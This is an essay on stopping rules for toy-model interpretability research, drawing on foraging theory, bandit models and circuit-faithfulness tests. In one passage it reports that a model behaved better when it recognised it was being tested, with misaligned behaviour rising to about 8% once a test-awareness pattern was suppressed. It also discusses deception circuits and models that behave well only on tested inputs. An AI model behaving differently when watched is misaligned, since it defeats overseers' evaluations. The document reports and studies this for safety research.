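# When to Finish and When to Abandon a Toy-Model Investigation in Alignment Research

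## Toy models, partial understanding and the decision to stop

In alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend, a toy model is a small neural network that researchers study because it is easier to analyze than a large one. They usually train it on a simple task, such as adding two numbers or finding the largest number in a list. Alignment is difficult partly because developers don't write the inner workings of a modern AI system by hand. They choose a training procedure that adjusts millions or billions of numbers, and they can't tell why the finished system works just by looking at those numbers.

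Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by the computations its internal parts carry out. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *Understanding AI from the Inside* and consider it most needed where watching a model's outputs is not enough. For example, a developer who wants to know that a model lacks some dangerous ability cannot learn this from behavioural tests, which can only show that an ability is present.

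Large models are very hard to analyse in this way, so researchers turn to small ones. With a toy model they can inspect every number, they often know what a correct solution would look like, and they can retrain the network in minutes to see whether the same solution reappears. According to The Transmitter, the AI company Anthropic used networks of 2 to 40 neurons to explore when neurons come to respond to several unrelated inputs. There is no sharp line between a toy model and a real one. The blog post *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?* treats simplicity as a matter of degree, and in more than one dimension. For example, an image network can be complex even though its training set of ten pictures is very simple.

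### Taking a small network apart

Suppose a researcher trains a tiny network to report the larger of two numbers. Between input and output sit three neurons. Each neuron multiplies the two inputs by fixed numbers, its weights, and adds the results. If the sum is positive, that sum is the neuron's activation; if not, its activation is zero. The output is a weighted sum of the three activations. The researcher prints out all nine weights, rounds them, and gets this:

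| Neuron | Weight on first input | Weight on second input | Weight in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| B | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| C | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The weights suggest a hypothesis. Neuron A computes how far the first number exceeds the second, and gives zero if it doesn't. B and C together restore the second number, B when it is positive and C when it is negative. So the output is the second number plus any excess of the first over it, which is the larger of the two. Writing x and y for the inputs and r(z) for "z if positive, otherwise zero":

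r(x − y) + r(y) − r(−y) = y + r(x − y) = the larger of x and y.

Next the researcher checks the activations. For the inputs 7 and 4, A should be 3, B should be 4, C should be 0 and the output should be 7. The researcher then runs a harder test by switching off part of the network. If the hypothesis is right, forcing A to zero should make the network always output the second number, so 7 and 4 should now give 4, while 4 and 7 should still give 7. If the result is different, the researcher goes back to the weights.

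If the researcher had only ever fed the network positive numbers, C would have stayed at zero, and the researcher would naturally have concluded that A and B compute the output and C does nothing. That explanation fits every input tried, but for −2 and −5 it predicts 3, while the network correctly gives −2. A trained network would also have weights like 0.98 and −1.03, and an explanation in round numbers would not account for the small errors they cause. Some researchers would still consider this network understood, while others would not.

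A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out one identifiable computation, as B and C do when they reproduce the second number. A polysemantic neuron is one that appears to respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example, a neuron in an image classifier, reacted to the faces of cats but also to cars seen from the front. Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them. It became the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons but is still a hypothesis, and Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the early evidence for it.

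If concepts do overlap, researchers have to separate them before studying them. They usually use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a few active features from a large set, in the hope that each feature stands for one concept. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes an alternative, training networks whose neurons have only a few dozen connections each instead of thousands. For simple behaviours, these networks contain small circuits that people can follow and that are sufficient to produce the behaviour.

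### How an investigation ends

Researchers finish an investigation when they end it because it has met a stated standard of understanding. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) published a collection of very small networks as *AlgZoo* (2026). ARC considers one of them, which has ten parameters (adjustable numbers), fully understood because its researchers could work out the network's error rate from the weights.

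Abandoning an investigation means ending it before it has met its standard, whether or not anyone publishes the partial result. Some abandoned work is written up. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) include minor points that the team expects never to turn into a paper, and the team asks readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. When abandoned work goes unpublished, the next researcher with the same idea may spend months repeating it, and anyone who tries to learn from the published record will see too few dead ends.

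Researchers can also hand an investigation over to other people. After working hard on a 432-parameter network and failing to fully understand it, ARC posted it as an open challenge. One reader on the forum LessWrong wrote a comment titled *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model :)*. By the definitions above, ARC still abandoned the investigation, but in a way that lets others continue it.

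A stopping rule is a condition, preferably set in advance, under which a researcher ends an investigation. It can go wrong in two directions.

### Stopping too early and stopping too late

A researcher who stops too early risks publishing a wrong or partial explanation that others may then build on. Barez and colleagues give the example of networks trained on group operations, which are rules for combining two items into a third, as two turns of a square combine into one. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues proposed an explanation of the algorithm these networks learned. In 2024, Stander and colleagues argued that this explanation was incomplete and offered another. In 2025, Wu and colleagues showed that both were incomplete and gave a broader explanation that incorporated them. All three studies were careful work on small networks, but the evidence available at each point fit more than one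 explanation.

Partial understanding can create false confidence that a model is safe. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computations, finds no circuit for deception, and reports that there is none. That report may be badly wrong about the whole model, even though it is accurate for the part examined. They recommend that researchers state how much they covered. This concerns completeness, which is how much of a network's behaviour an explanation accounts for, by a stated measure.

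A team that stops too late uses effort that could have gone to other questions. This is harder to document, since nobody can point to the discoveries that a team did not make. The best testimony comes from people looking back on their own work. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Neel Nanda and seven colleagues posted in December 2025, reviews the interpretability team's work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. The team had hoped that sparse autoencoders would give a readable version of any model's internal activity. It found designs with lower approximation error, but after the first six months it had not learned much about whether the hope was justified. Because the scores kept improving, the team had no signal to stop. The project was about a method rather than one toy model, but the same thing can happen in a toy-model investigation.

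Another researcher can publicly refute a premature explanation, as happened with the group operations, but there is no equivalent check on a project that runs too long. The usual protection is a time box, a fixed period for exploration after which the researchers must justify continuing. The DeepMind team aims for two weeks.

### Why the decision is hard

Researchers have no agreed test for when a network is understood. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), mechanistic interpretability does not yet have a shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description". Barez and colleagues also find no widely accepted standards of evaluation, and they note that researchers tune different methods to different goals, which makes the results hard to compare. ARC proposes judging an explanation by the mechanistic estimate it yields, which is an estimate of a network's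 performance deduced from its weights rather than from running it on samples. Other groups use other measures, so they may disagree about whether a project is finished.

Even with an agreed measure, the researcher would not be measuring what matters most. Toy models are valuable mainly for what carries over to larger models, and that is very hard to judge from the toy model alone. Barez and colleagues distinguish two ways in which separately trained networks might resemble each other: they might arrive at the same algorithm, or they might also represent information internally in the same way. The evidence for shared algorithms is better. If only the algorithms recur, a complete account of one network may not apply to the next. The last stage of a full explanation tends to deal with the details of one particular set of weights, so it could be the part that transfers least. But a researcher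 who skips that stage may never find out which details were quirks of that network.

The larger models are changing too. Google DeepMind's team reports that most existing techniques struggle with the behaviours that matter today, which involve big models, long chains of written reasoning and complex environments. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. A researcher who spends a year finishing a toy model may find that the question it was meant to help answer has changed.

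### Stopping rules in statistics

Statisticians have long used the phrase "stopping rule" for a different problem, deciding when to stop collecting data. The doctors running a clinical trial, for example, may decide in advance to compare the two groups after every hundred patients and to end the trial early if the difference passes a set threshold. Because the hypothesis stays the same and the data arrive in batches, a mathematician can calculate how often a given rule will lead to a false conclusion. Someone studying a toy model can run the network on as many inputs as they like, but is limited by time and ideas. Their hypothesis may also change from week to week, so they can't calculate a comparable error rate.

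Both kinds of rule guard against the temptation to stop as soon as the result looks good, and they work best when the researcher commits to them before seeing it. Both also require the researcher to weigh the time and resources needed to continue against the chance that more work would change the conclusion.

### The case for completeness and the case for breadth

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, argues briefly for understanding models completely in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares this to debugging software, where printing out a few values gives a programmer a few hints at a time, some possibly misleading, while a proper debugger reveals many wrong assumptions at once. Future AI systems will also probably be very different from present ones, so a safety method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. People who know why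 it works have some chance of predicting the failure. Gao treats small models as steps towards complete understanding. Researchers would learn a lot about how to build an interpretable GPT-2 from a fully interpretable GPT-1, the first and smallest of OpenAI's GPT language models. ARC adds that the field has put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex models, compared with partly understanding enormously complex ones. If researchers still can't fully understand a model with a few hundred parameters, they can't fully understand one with billions.

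A commenter on Gao's post objected that full understanding is unattainable. To answer even one question about a model with certainty, a person would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in it overturns the answer, which would still require knowing all of its detail. This is a stronger objection to the distant goal than to the toy model, because a patient person might master all of a toy model's detail.

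Breadth is the number of different networks, behaviours or questions that researchers study with a given amount of effort. The argument for breadth starts from the observation that partial understanding is often useful. Google DeepMind's team points to Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. The model had become good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a pattern associated with being tested from the model's internal activity, the rate rose to roughly 8%. They had derived the pattern from a single pair of contrasting prompts and had a very incomplete picture of how the model worked internally. The example concerns a large model, so it supports moving on to other questions more directly than it supports studying many toy models.

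*When I say "toy models", what do I mean?* favours exploring many toy models over studying one carefully. Even when each network is only half understood, comparing several can show whether the same mechanism appears in more than one. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) wants researchers to analyse problems that matter, and not only toy problems chosen to illustrate a method in the hope that someone else will apply it. He also wants more deep theory, so his position does not clearly support either side.

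Gao and the DeepMind team agree that research needs regular feedback from measurement, but they disagree about what to measure. Gao would use stricter and stricter tests of whether explanations are faithful to the network, although every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests devised so far. The DeepMind team would judge even the most ambitious work by its results on proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on current models that stand in for the real goal and show whether an insight is useful.

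## What theories of search say about when to stop

Ecologists and economists developed stopping rules long before anyone studied toy models. The ecologists considered an animal feeding in a patch that yields less the longer the animal stays. The economists' standard case is closer to an oil executive drilling a new site without knowing whether it holds any oil. A toy-model investigation can resemble either case. Sometimes a researcher keeps learning about a network, but more slowly each week. At other times, weeks pass without any explanation, and nobody can tell whether one is within reach.

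### When each week teaches less than the last

In 1976 the biologist Eric Charnov published the marginal value theorem, a rule for when an animal should leave one patch of food for the next. The animal should leave when its current rate of gain falls to the average rate it can achieve in the long run, including travel time between patches. People picking apples face the same problem. The low fruit is quick to pick, and someone who picks every tree bare will bring home fewer apples than someone who moves on sooner.

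For a toy model, the food is insight, and the travel is the time it takes to choose another network, train it and read enough to start learning something. Suppose that each network holds an amount of insight G, and that after t weeks a researcher has gained

G(1 − e^(−t/a)), with a = 3 weeks.

On this curve the researcher picks up about 28% of the remaining insight every week, so progress is fastest at the start and never quite ends. If switching takes s weeks and the researcher leaves each network after T weeks, the long-run rate R is the gain from one network divided by the length of the whole cycle:

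R = G(1 − e^(−T/a)) / (T + s).

R is highest when staying a moment longer would neither raise nor lower it. That happens when the current rate of gain, on the left below, equals the long-run rate, on the right:

(G/a) e^(−T/a) = G(1 − e^(−T/a)) / (T + s).

G cancels, and the condition simplifies to e^(T/a) = 1 + (T + s)/a. Solving this numerically gives:

| Switching time | Best time to leave | Share of the insight gained | Long-run rate |
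|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 2.2 weeks | 51% | 0.16 G per week |
| 4 weeks | 3.9 weeks | 72% | 0.09 G per week |
| 12 weeks | 5.8 weeks | 86% | 0.05 G per week |

The longer it takes to switch to another network, the longer the researcher should stay with the current one. But even if switching takes twelve weeks, the researcher should leave while there is still some insight left to gain. As long as there are other networks to study, the long-run rate of insight is above zero. The rate from the current network keeps falling towards zero, so it must drop below the long-run rate before the explanation is complete.

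Ignoring this can greatly reduce how much insight a researcher gains. If switching networks takes one week, a researcher who leaves each network at the best moment studies about 16 in a year and gains 8.4 G in total. One who insists on 95% of the insight needs nine weeks for each network, studies about five, and gains 4.9 G.

*Foraging as an evidence accumulation process* (2018) models an animal that burns energy at the same constant rate while feeding and while travelling. This lowers both sides of the equation by the same amount, so the best time to leave doesn't change. For the same reason, a researcher's salary doesn't affect when to stop a project, but what the researcher could be learning elsewhere does.

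Charnov also allowed for patches of different quality, and *The exploration-exploitation trade-off in a foraging task is affected by mood-related arousal* writes out the case of two types. The animal should leave every patch when its rate of gain falls to the same level. If half of the available networks hold twice as much insight as the others, and switching takes a week, the researcher should spend about 2.8 weeks on each rich network and 0.8 weeks on each ordinary one. If all the networks were ordinary, the researcher should spend 2.2 weeks on each. How long to spend on a toy model therefore also depends on what other models are available.

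### When the last piece is worth the most

The argument against completeness depends on the shape of the curve. *Normative theory of patch foraging decisions* (2020) finds that when food comes in separate items, an animal should sometimes stay until it has eaten everything. If a patch holds only a few items, the animal may still be finding food at a better than average rate just before it takes the last one. A three-neuron network could be similar, since a researcher who understands two of the neurons has only one left to explain.

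A more important exception arises when most of the value comes from the last piece, as could easily be true of a search for a deception circuit. Suppose a complete explanation takes nine weeks and is worth an extra 2G beyond the value given by the curve. With a week of switching time, finishing every network yields (0.95G + 2G)/10, or about 0.30G per week, roughly 80% more than leaving each one after 2.2 weeks. Finishing becomes the better policy once the extra value exceeds about two-thirds of G.

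A researcher who watched only the current rate of gain would still leave too early and miss the extra value. Green (2004), in *A simpler, more general method of finding the optimal foraging strategy*, describes how Allan Oaten and John McNamara corrected Charnov's rule. Under their correction, the animal should stay if any plan for the rest of the visit has an expected gain, divided by its expected time, that beats the best long-run rate. In the example, a researcher at week 2.2 can expect to gain 2.4 G in the remaining 6.8 weeks. That is about 0.36 G per week, so the researcher should stay.

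I think of this as the best theoretical case for completeness, but it's also easy to abuse.

The example assumes the researcher knows in advance that nine weeks will be enough. In practice people rarely know this, and the leader of a hopeless project would also say that it only needs a few more weeks.

In Oaten's version, animals can't tell a rich patch from a poor one until they have searched it, so searching gives them information as well as food. Suppose a patch has many spots, each of which may hold one prey, and every possible share of filled spots is equally likely before the search. After searching t spots and finding x prey, the animal should estimate the chance of prey in the next spot as (x + 1)/(t + 2). If the first three spots are empty, this estimate falls from one in two to one in five. Green points out that it can be worth staying in a patch that looks poor, especially at the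 beginning, to learn how good it is. By the same reasoning, a bad first week with a toy model isn't always a reason to abandon it.

People don't follow these rules closely. In *Differential patch-leaving behavior during probabilistic foraging in humans and gerbils*, some people searched each patch for far too long, although the experimenters had told them that trying to find every reward would hurt their overall result. The gerbils didn't make this mistake. The task was nothing like research, but the result suggests that people can feel an urge to finish even after a clear warning against it.

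### When there may be nothing to find

Economists model the second situation as a bandit problem, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A player repeatedly chooses between a safe option with a known payoff and a risky option that may be good or bad, and can find out which only by trying it. In the version that *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) made standard, a good risky option pays out at random moments and a bad one never does.

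*Optimal Contracts for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) uses a simpler model with a single prize, which suits a research project better. The project is either tractable or intractable. If it is tractable, each week of work brings a breakthrough at rate λ, and the breakthrough is worth V and ends the project. If it is intractable, no amount of work will produce a breakthrough. Each week of work costs c, which can stand for what the researcher would have gained by spending that week on something else.

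Take a hundred projects of which half are tractable, with λ = 0.25. In the first week, about 11 of the 50 tractable projects produce a breakthrough. That leaves 39 tractable projects and 50 intractable ones, so a researcher still waiting after a week should put the chance that the project is tractable at 39 in 89, or 44%. In general, if p₀ is the belief at the start, the belief after t weeks without a breakthrough is

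p(t) = p₀e^(−λt) / (p₀e^(−λt) + 1 − p₀).

After four weeks it is 27%, and after six weeks 18%.

To find the stopping point, compare the cost and benefit of a little more work. A short period of length dt costs c·dt and brings a breakthrough with probability pλ·dt, so its expected benefit is pλV·dt. Work is worthwhile as long as pλV is at least c, and the researcher should stop when the belief falls to

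p* = c/(λV).

There is no reason to continue below p* in the hope of learning something encouraging. The only encouraging news in this model is the breakthrough itself, and V already includes its value. Combining the two formulas gives the time until stopping:

t* = (1/λ) ln[ (p₀/(1 − p₀)) × (λV/c − 1) ].

With p₀ = 0.5, λ = 0.25 and c = 1, the results are:

| Value of a breakthrough (V) | Belief at which to stop | Time until stopping | Share of tractable projects abandoned |
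|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 1.6 weeks | 67% |
| 20 | 20% | 5.5 weeks | 25% |
| 40 | 10% | 8.8 weeks | 11% |

If V is 8 or less, the researcher shouldn't start at all.

With V = 10, a researcher who follows the best possible rule still abandons two-thirds of the projects that would have worked (last column), and 40% of all abandoned projects were tractable. So if someone later reopens an abandoned investigation and succeeds, the first researcher was not necessarily wrong to stop. Judging that decision requires knowing what the researcher could reasonably have believed at the time and how the other abandoned projects would have turned out.

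Halac and colleagues show that a more able researcher should sometimes stop sooner. Higher ability makes another week more valuable if the project is tractable, but it also makes a week without success stronger evidence that it isn't. With V = 20, a researcher with λ = 0.1 shouldn't start, one with λ = 0.25 should give up after 5.5 weeks, and one with λ = 1 should give up after 2.9 weeks. Better research tools could therefore lengthen or shorten the time a researcher should spend on a network that is hard to understand.

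V has to include whatever the breakthrough makes possible later. *Bandits in the lab* (Hoelzemann and Klein, 2021) describes an experiment in which a safe option yields 10 points a second. A good risky option yields 2,500 points about once every hundred seconds, or 25 points a second on average, and each game lasts two minutes on average. A player who cares only about the immediate payoff should stop when the probability that the risky option is good falls to 10/25, or 40%. But a first success also reveals that the option is good, and the player can then use it for the rest of the game, which is worth another 1,800 points. With V = 4,300, the formula c/(λV) gives 23%, the threshold that Keller and colleagues derive for a lone player. If understanding one toy model gives researchers a method they can use on others, it is worth pursuing for longer than the explanation alone would justify.

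Two features of this model fit research poorly. First, the researcher can only wait for a breakthrough, while in practice people also improve their chances, for example by building better tools or training a cleaner version of the network. Kudinova (2023) adds such investments to the model and finds that they affect how people experiment and learn, beyond their direct benefits. Second, a period without news always lowers the researcher's confidence. Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016), in *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design*, contrast this with models in which the only possible news is bad, so confidence rises as long as nothing goes wrong and the player continues until something does. A researcher testing an explanation is in that position, since each passed test makes the explanation more credible. A rule that ends a project after two weeks without news would therefore make sense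 while searching for a hypothesis but not while testing one.

*A Short Survey on Bandit Experiments* (Hudja and Woods, 2024) reports that people tend to explore a single unknown option less than is optimal in theory, but tend to explore too much when they have several. Outside funding may add to the under-exploration. *The Financing of Innovation* (Bergemann and Hege, 2005) finds that investors stop funding an uncertain research project earlier than would be efficient. Together with the foraging results, this evidence gives no general reason to tell researchers to be more or less patient.

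A researcher with several uncertain projects faces a harder problem, because each could be dropped and picked up again. John Gittins found that the problem can be split up by calculating a single number for each project, the Gittins index. This is roughly the smallest guaranteed weekly payoff for which the researcher would give up that project permanently. The best policy is to work on the project with the highest index, and to switch when another project's index becomes higher. A little-explored project can have a high index even if its expected payoff is modest, because it might turn out to be very good. As Hoelzemann and Klein note, the result requires the projects to be independent, and only the one being worked on to change. Toy models violate this, since researchers study one network partly to learn about others. The time it takes to switch projects is also a problem for the result.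 The index is still a useful reminder that a researcher can return to an abandoned project.

### How a field should divide its effort

The theories so far consider a single researcher, but a field can pursue several approaches at once, and the best choice for the field may differ from the best choice for each person in it. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher illustrates this with chemists trying to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography or guess and build models. Everyone agrees that crystallography is more likely to work, so every chemist chooses it, and years later they are all still working on the problem.

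Kitcher asks how someone in charge of all N chemists should assign them. Suppose that n people working on the first method succeed with probability p₁(1 − e^(−kn)). Here p₁ is the chance of success with unlimited staff, and k describes how quickly the method responds to extra people. The second method has the same form, with p₂ in place of p₁. Assuming that at most one of the methods can work, the chance of success is highest when moving one more person from one method to the other would make no difference. This gives

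n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/(2k).

For example, with ten researchers, k = 0.3, p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.2, the formula puts about seven people on the better method and three on the worse one. The chance of success is then about 65%, compared with 57% if all ten choose the better method. The three on the worse method help the field, even though each would have better prospects on the better one.

This supports breadth, but Kitcher also considers methods that achieve little until enough people work on them. If a method needs the whole community to reach its potential, splitting the community is a mistake. Fully understanding a moderately complex network may take this kind of concentrated effort. If so, ten people working on ten networks could finish none of them.

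Kitcher's historical examples are about people who refused to stop. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could be strong enough to move continents. Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing the theory of continental drift anyway. Kitcher argues that geology was better off for having them, even if the evidence at the time was against them. This example is biased because drift turned out to be right, but he makes the same argument about Joseph Priestley, who defended the incorrect phlogiston theory of burning long after most chemists had given it up.

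Kitcher's model assumes a planner who knows each method's chances of success, which no real planner does. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon criticised the model, and the project *Division of Cognitive Labor* describes their alternative, in which scientists explore a landscape of approaches without knowing where the valuable ones are. A community is also not guaranteed to arrive at a good division of labor by itself. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that a good division depends on institutions as well as on an invisible hand.

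One obstacle is that published insight benefits people who did none of the work. Bolton and Harris (1999), in *Strategic Experimentation*, treat information from experiments as a public good, which gives each person a reason to wait for others to produce it. In the one-prize model, suppose that a breakthrough is worth 10 to each of two researchers, or 20 to the pair. Together they should continue until their belief falls to 20%, after a total of 5.5 weeks of work. But each of them, counting only their own benefit, wants to stop at 40%, after a total of 1.6 weeks. Hörner and Skrzypacz report the same pattern for the model of Keller and colleagues. In its symmetric equilibrium, a group does no more exploration in total than one person would do alone, and takes longer because everyone slows down as their belief nears the threshold.

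Bolton and Harris also find an opposing effect. If my results might persuade you to start exploring, I have an extra reason to explore now. This effect exists only if results can be encouraging without settling the question. If the only possible good news is a decisive breakthrough, work that doesn't produce one makes everyone more pessimistic.

Hoelzemann and Klein tested for free riding with 100 people in Sydney, in groups of two or three. In some groups, everyone's risky option had the same quality, so players could learn from each other. In the others, the options were unrelated. Pairs who could learn from each other chose the risky option 59% of the time before a first success, compared with 82% for the other pairs. Some of this difference is sensible, because two people who share results become pessimistic faster. But players who could learn from each other also explored less than the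 others at the same level of belief, in the range where the theory predicts free riding. They often took turns, with one person exploring while the others watched.

Unlike these players, alignment researchers usually get credit for being the first to explain a network. That could offset free riding, or even draw too many people to the same popular network. Researchers also see less than the players did, because they can often see that another team has stopped working on something, but not what the team found. Hörner and Skrzypacz describe this case, in which people observe each other's choices but not the results, as largely unsolved. Other remedies for free riding include rewards for sharing partial results and deadlines. *Collaborating* (Bonatti and Hörner, 2011) finds that deadlines help in joint projects.

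### Can anyone set a time limit?

Philosophers of science had a similar debate in the 1970s. Imre Lakatos held that scientists should judge research programmes rather than single theories. A research programme is a series of theories built around a core that its supporters protect from refutation. It is progressive if its changes lead to new predictions, some of which come true. It is degenerating if its supporters only adjust it to fit what others have already found.

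Lakatos allowed scientists to keep working on a degenerating programme, because some programmes recover. In 1815 William Prout proposed that all atomic weights are whole-number multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine, at about 35.5, was an exception, and many chemists gave the idea up. A century later, researchers found that natural chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, with weights close to 35 and 37.

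Paul Feyerabend replied that Lakatos's standards were useless in practice without a time limit, because they never required anyone to stop. He added that any limit would be arbitrary, because if it was reasonable to wait that long, it could be reasonable to wait a little longer. Lakatos answered that people may stick with a degenerating programme as long as they are honest about its poor record and the risk they are taking. He added that journals could reasonably refuse their papers and that foundations could refuse them money. Feyerabend thought this conceded his point, since it left the individual scientist free to do anything.

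The bandit model is a partial answer to Feyerabend. Waiting a little longer always takes time, and its expected benefit falls with every week without a result, so at some point the benefit no longer justifies the time. Because this limit depends on the time required as well as the evidence, reaching it doesn't imply that the programme is false. In the example with V = 10, the researcher stops while still thinking that there is a 40% chance of success.

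Anyone who asks for more time because the problem is hard and breakthroughs take longer than expected should also have to explain why solving it is worth more. If λ is 0.05 and not 0.25, four weeks without a breakthrough reduce the belief only from 50% to 45%, but each week of work is also worth less. At V = 20, the project would barely break even if success were certain. To justify continuing at a belief of 45%, a supporter would have to claim that V is more than 44. Feyerabend's objection still has some force, because nobody can prove such a claim wrong. Kitcher's argument makes this less worrying, since a field can tolerate a few people who hold out as long as most of its members don't.

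### Which numbers a researcher can know

Researchers can record how long they take to switch projects, and they know roughly what they would do with another week. The value of the insight is much harder to estimate, because nobody has a unit for it and the beginning of a project gives little indication of how much is left. For example, one network might have G = 1 and a = 3 weeks, while another has twice as much insight that comes out half as fast, so that G = 2 and a = 6 weeks. After a week, the researcher has gained 0.28 from the first or 0.31 from the second, and could not tell the difference. Yet if the alternatives are like the first network and switching takes a week, the best time to stop is after 2.2 weeks on the first and 4.3 weeks on the second.

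The value of a breakthrough, V, is probably the worst of these unknowns, because it depends on whether the result carries over to much larger models. Since the researcher doesn't learn V until the end, the calculation should use its average, which makes the stopping time very sensitive to unlikely possibilities. Someone who thinks V is probably 10 but gives a one-in-ten chance to 100, a guess nobody can check, should use 19. That raises the stopping time from 1.6 weeks to 5.3.

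A team could in principle estimate the starting belief p₀ and the rate λ from past projects. The published record is unsuitable for this because abandoned investigations often go unpublished. The team could keep its own list of projects, including the failures, but the list would take years to become informative.

Some conclusions need much less precision. In Charnov's model, leaving slightly before or after the best time barely lowers the long-run rate. With one week of switching time, leaving after anything from 1.5 to 3 weeks gives a rate within about 3% of the best, while staying nine weeks lowers it by about 40%. So a rough time box can capture most of the benefit, though the models can't be used to justify any particular length. The 2.2 weeks in the example is close to the Google DeepMind team's two-week time box only because the example assumes a = 3.

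The models also support setting a stopping date in advance in one case, when only a breakthrough could change the researcher's mind. The researcher can then predict on the first day how their confidence will change without one, so they can calculate the stopping date and lose nothing by committing to it. If partial results arrive along the way, a fixed date ignores what they show, and it would be better to decide in advance which results would justify an extension.

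Time already spent matters only as evidence about whether the investigation will succeed. Six weeks without a breakthrough are a reason to be more pessimistic, and they don't oblige the researcher to continue. Before setting a limit, a researcher should ask whether half an explanation would be worth about half as much as a whole one. If so, the case for moving on early is strong. If a partial explanation is worth almost nothing, the researcher should either plan to finish or not start. How much a partial explanation is worth depends largely on how one measures understanding.

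## Tests of whether a network is fully understood

Researchers can finish an investigation only if they have a standard to meet, and the standards in use differ widely. The loosest require only that a proposed circuit can produce one behaviour by itself, while the strictest require an explanation that accounts even for the network's mistakes.

### Three tests of a circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang and four colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with about 124 million parameters, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, so people call their result the indirect-object circuit. It consists of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the parts that move information from one word to another. Roughly, some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others pass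 this on to the end of the sentence, and a last group copies the name that isn't repeated.

Wang and colleagues scored the model by how strongly it preferred the right name to the wrong one. Write F(M) for the average score of the whole model. F(C) is the score when only the circuit is working, with an average over similar sentences standing in for the activity of everything else. They set three tests:

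- Faithfulness: F(C) should be close to F(M).
- Completeness: if a researcher removes the same group of parts K from the circuit and from the whole model, the two scores should still be close, whichever group K is.
- Minimality: for each part of the circuit, there should be some group K such that, once K is gone, removing that part as well changes the circuit's score noticeably.

The model scored 3.56 and the circuit 3.10, so the circuit recovered 87% of the behaviour. The completeness test matters because GPT-2 small has backup heads, which do little until the heads that normally copy the name are switched off, and then take over from them. A circuit without the backups could be faithful and still wrongly predict what happens when those heads are switched off. The published circuit behaved much like the model when the researchers removed parts at random, but a deliberate search found groups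 of parts whose removal made the two behave very differently.

The figure of 87% also depends on how it is measured. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders found that such scores can change a lot with choices that look minor, such as whether a researcher replaces the missing activity with an average or with activity from a different sentence, and whether they switch off whole parts or only the connections between them. A team that plans to stop at 90% could therefore reach its target just by changing how it switches things off, without learning anything. A team that uses such a score as a stopping rule should fix the method in advance as well as the number.

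Even a perfect score would apply to only one type of sentence, and GPT-2 small does many other things. Researchers can therefore use these tests to judge whether they have finished with a circuit, but not with the whole network.

### Proofs that get shorter with understanding

A proof leaves less room for this kind of adjustment. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to find the largest of several numbers. They then proved in several ways that its accuracy is at least a certain value.

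ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* relates understanding a network to the length and strength of proofs about its accuracy. At one extreme, a researcher can prove the exact accuracy by running the network on every possible input and counting the errors, but this proof is very long. A network that reads four numbers from 1 to 64 has 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 17 million. At the other extreme is the very short proof that accuracy can't be below 0%. In between, someone who knows how the network works can deal with many inputs in one step, which gives a shorter proof of the same guarantee or a better guarantee from a proof of the same length. In one of the proofs, the work grows with the cube of the number of possible values, so 64 values require about 260,000 cases.

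The guarantees become much weaker as the proofs get shorter. ARC thinks this is unavoidable, because a proof must allow for every way the parts of a network could interact and assume the worst about each one, even if the interaction has nothing to do with the behaviour being studied. Suppose that one neuron in an image network detects curves and a later neuron relies on it. To prove anything about the later neuron, a researcher would have to show that no other neuron cancels out the first. People who study circuits normally assume there is no such neuron until someone finds one.

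ARC therefore considers proof "too strict" for large networks and would rather make such assumptions openly. Nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but a tenth is the obvious guess because nobody has found a pattern in the digits. Similarly, ARC estimates a network's accuracy from whatever structure people have found in its weights, treats the rest as random, and revises the estimate if people find more. For the network that Gross and colleagues studied, this method came much closer to the real accuracy than the proofs did.

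### Estimates that have to beat sampling

ARC now calls such a figure a mechanistic estimate. It has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the main rule is not to assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an extreme example. Suppose our knowledge of a network's weights suggests an average output of 0, but the network returns 1 on each of a hundred random inputs. Normally we would conclude that it almost always returns 1. A mechanistic estimate can count the 1s only for those hundred inputs, which barely change the average, so it has to stay near 0 until someone finds a reason for the 1s in the weights.

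Sampling works well, but ARC is concerned about models that behave well on every input anyone tries and badly on some that nobody tries. Sampling is also impractical for very rare events. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Its probability is then 10⁻¹⁸, and a researcher would need about 10¹⁸ samples to measure it directly. A researcher who knew about the three conditions could estimate each condition's probability separately, with about 3 million samples in total.

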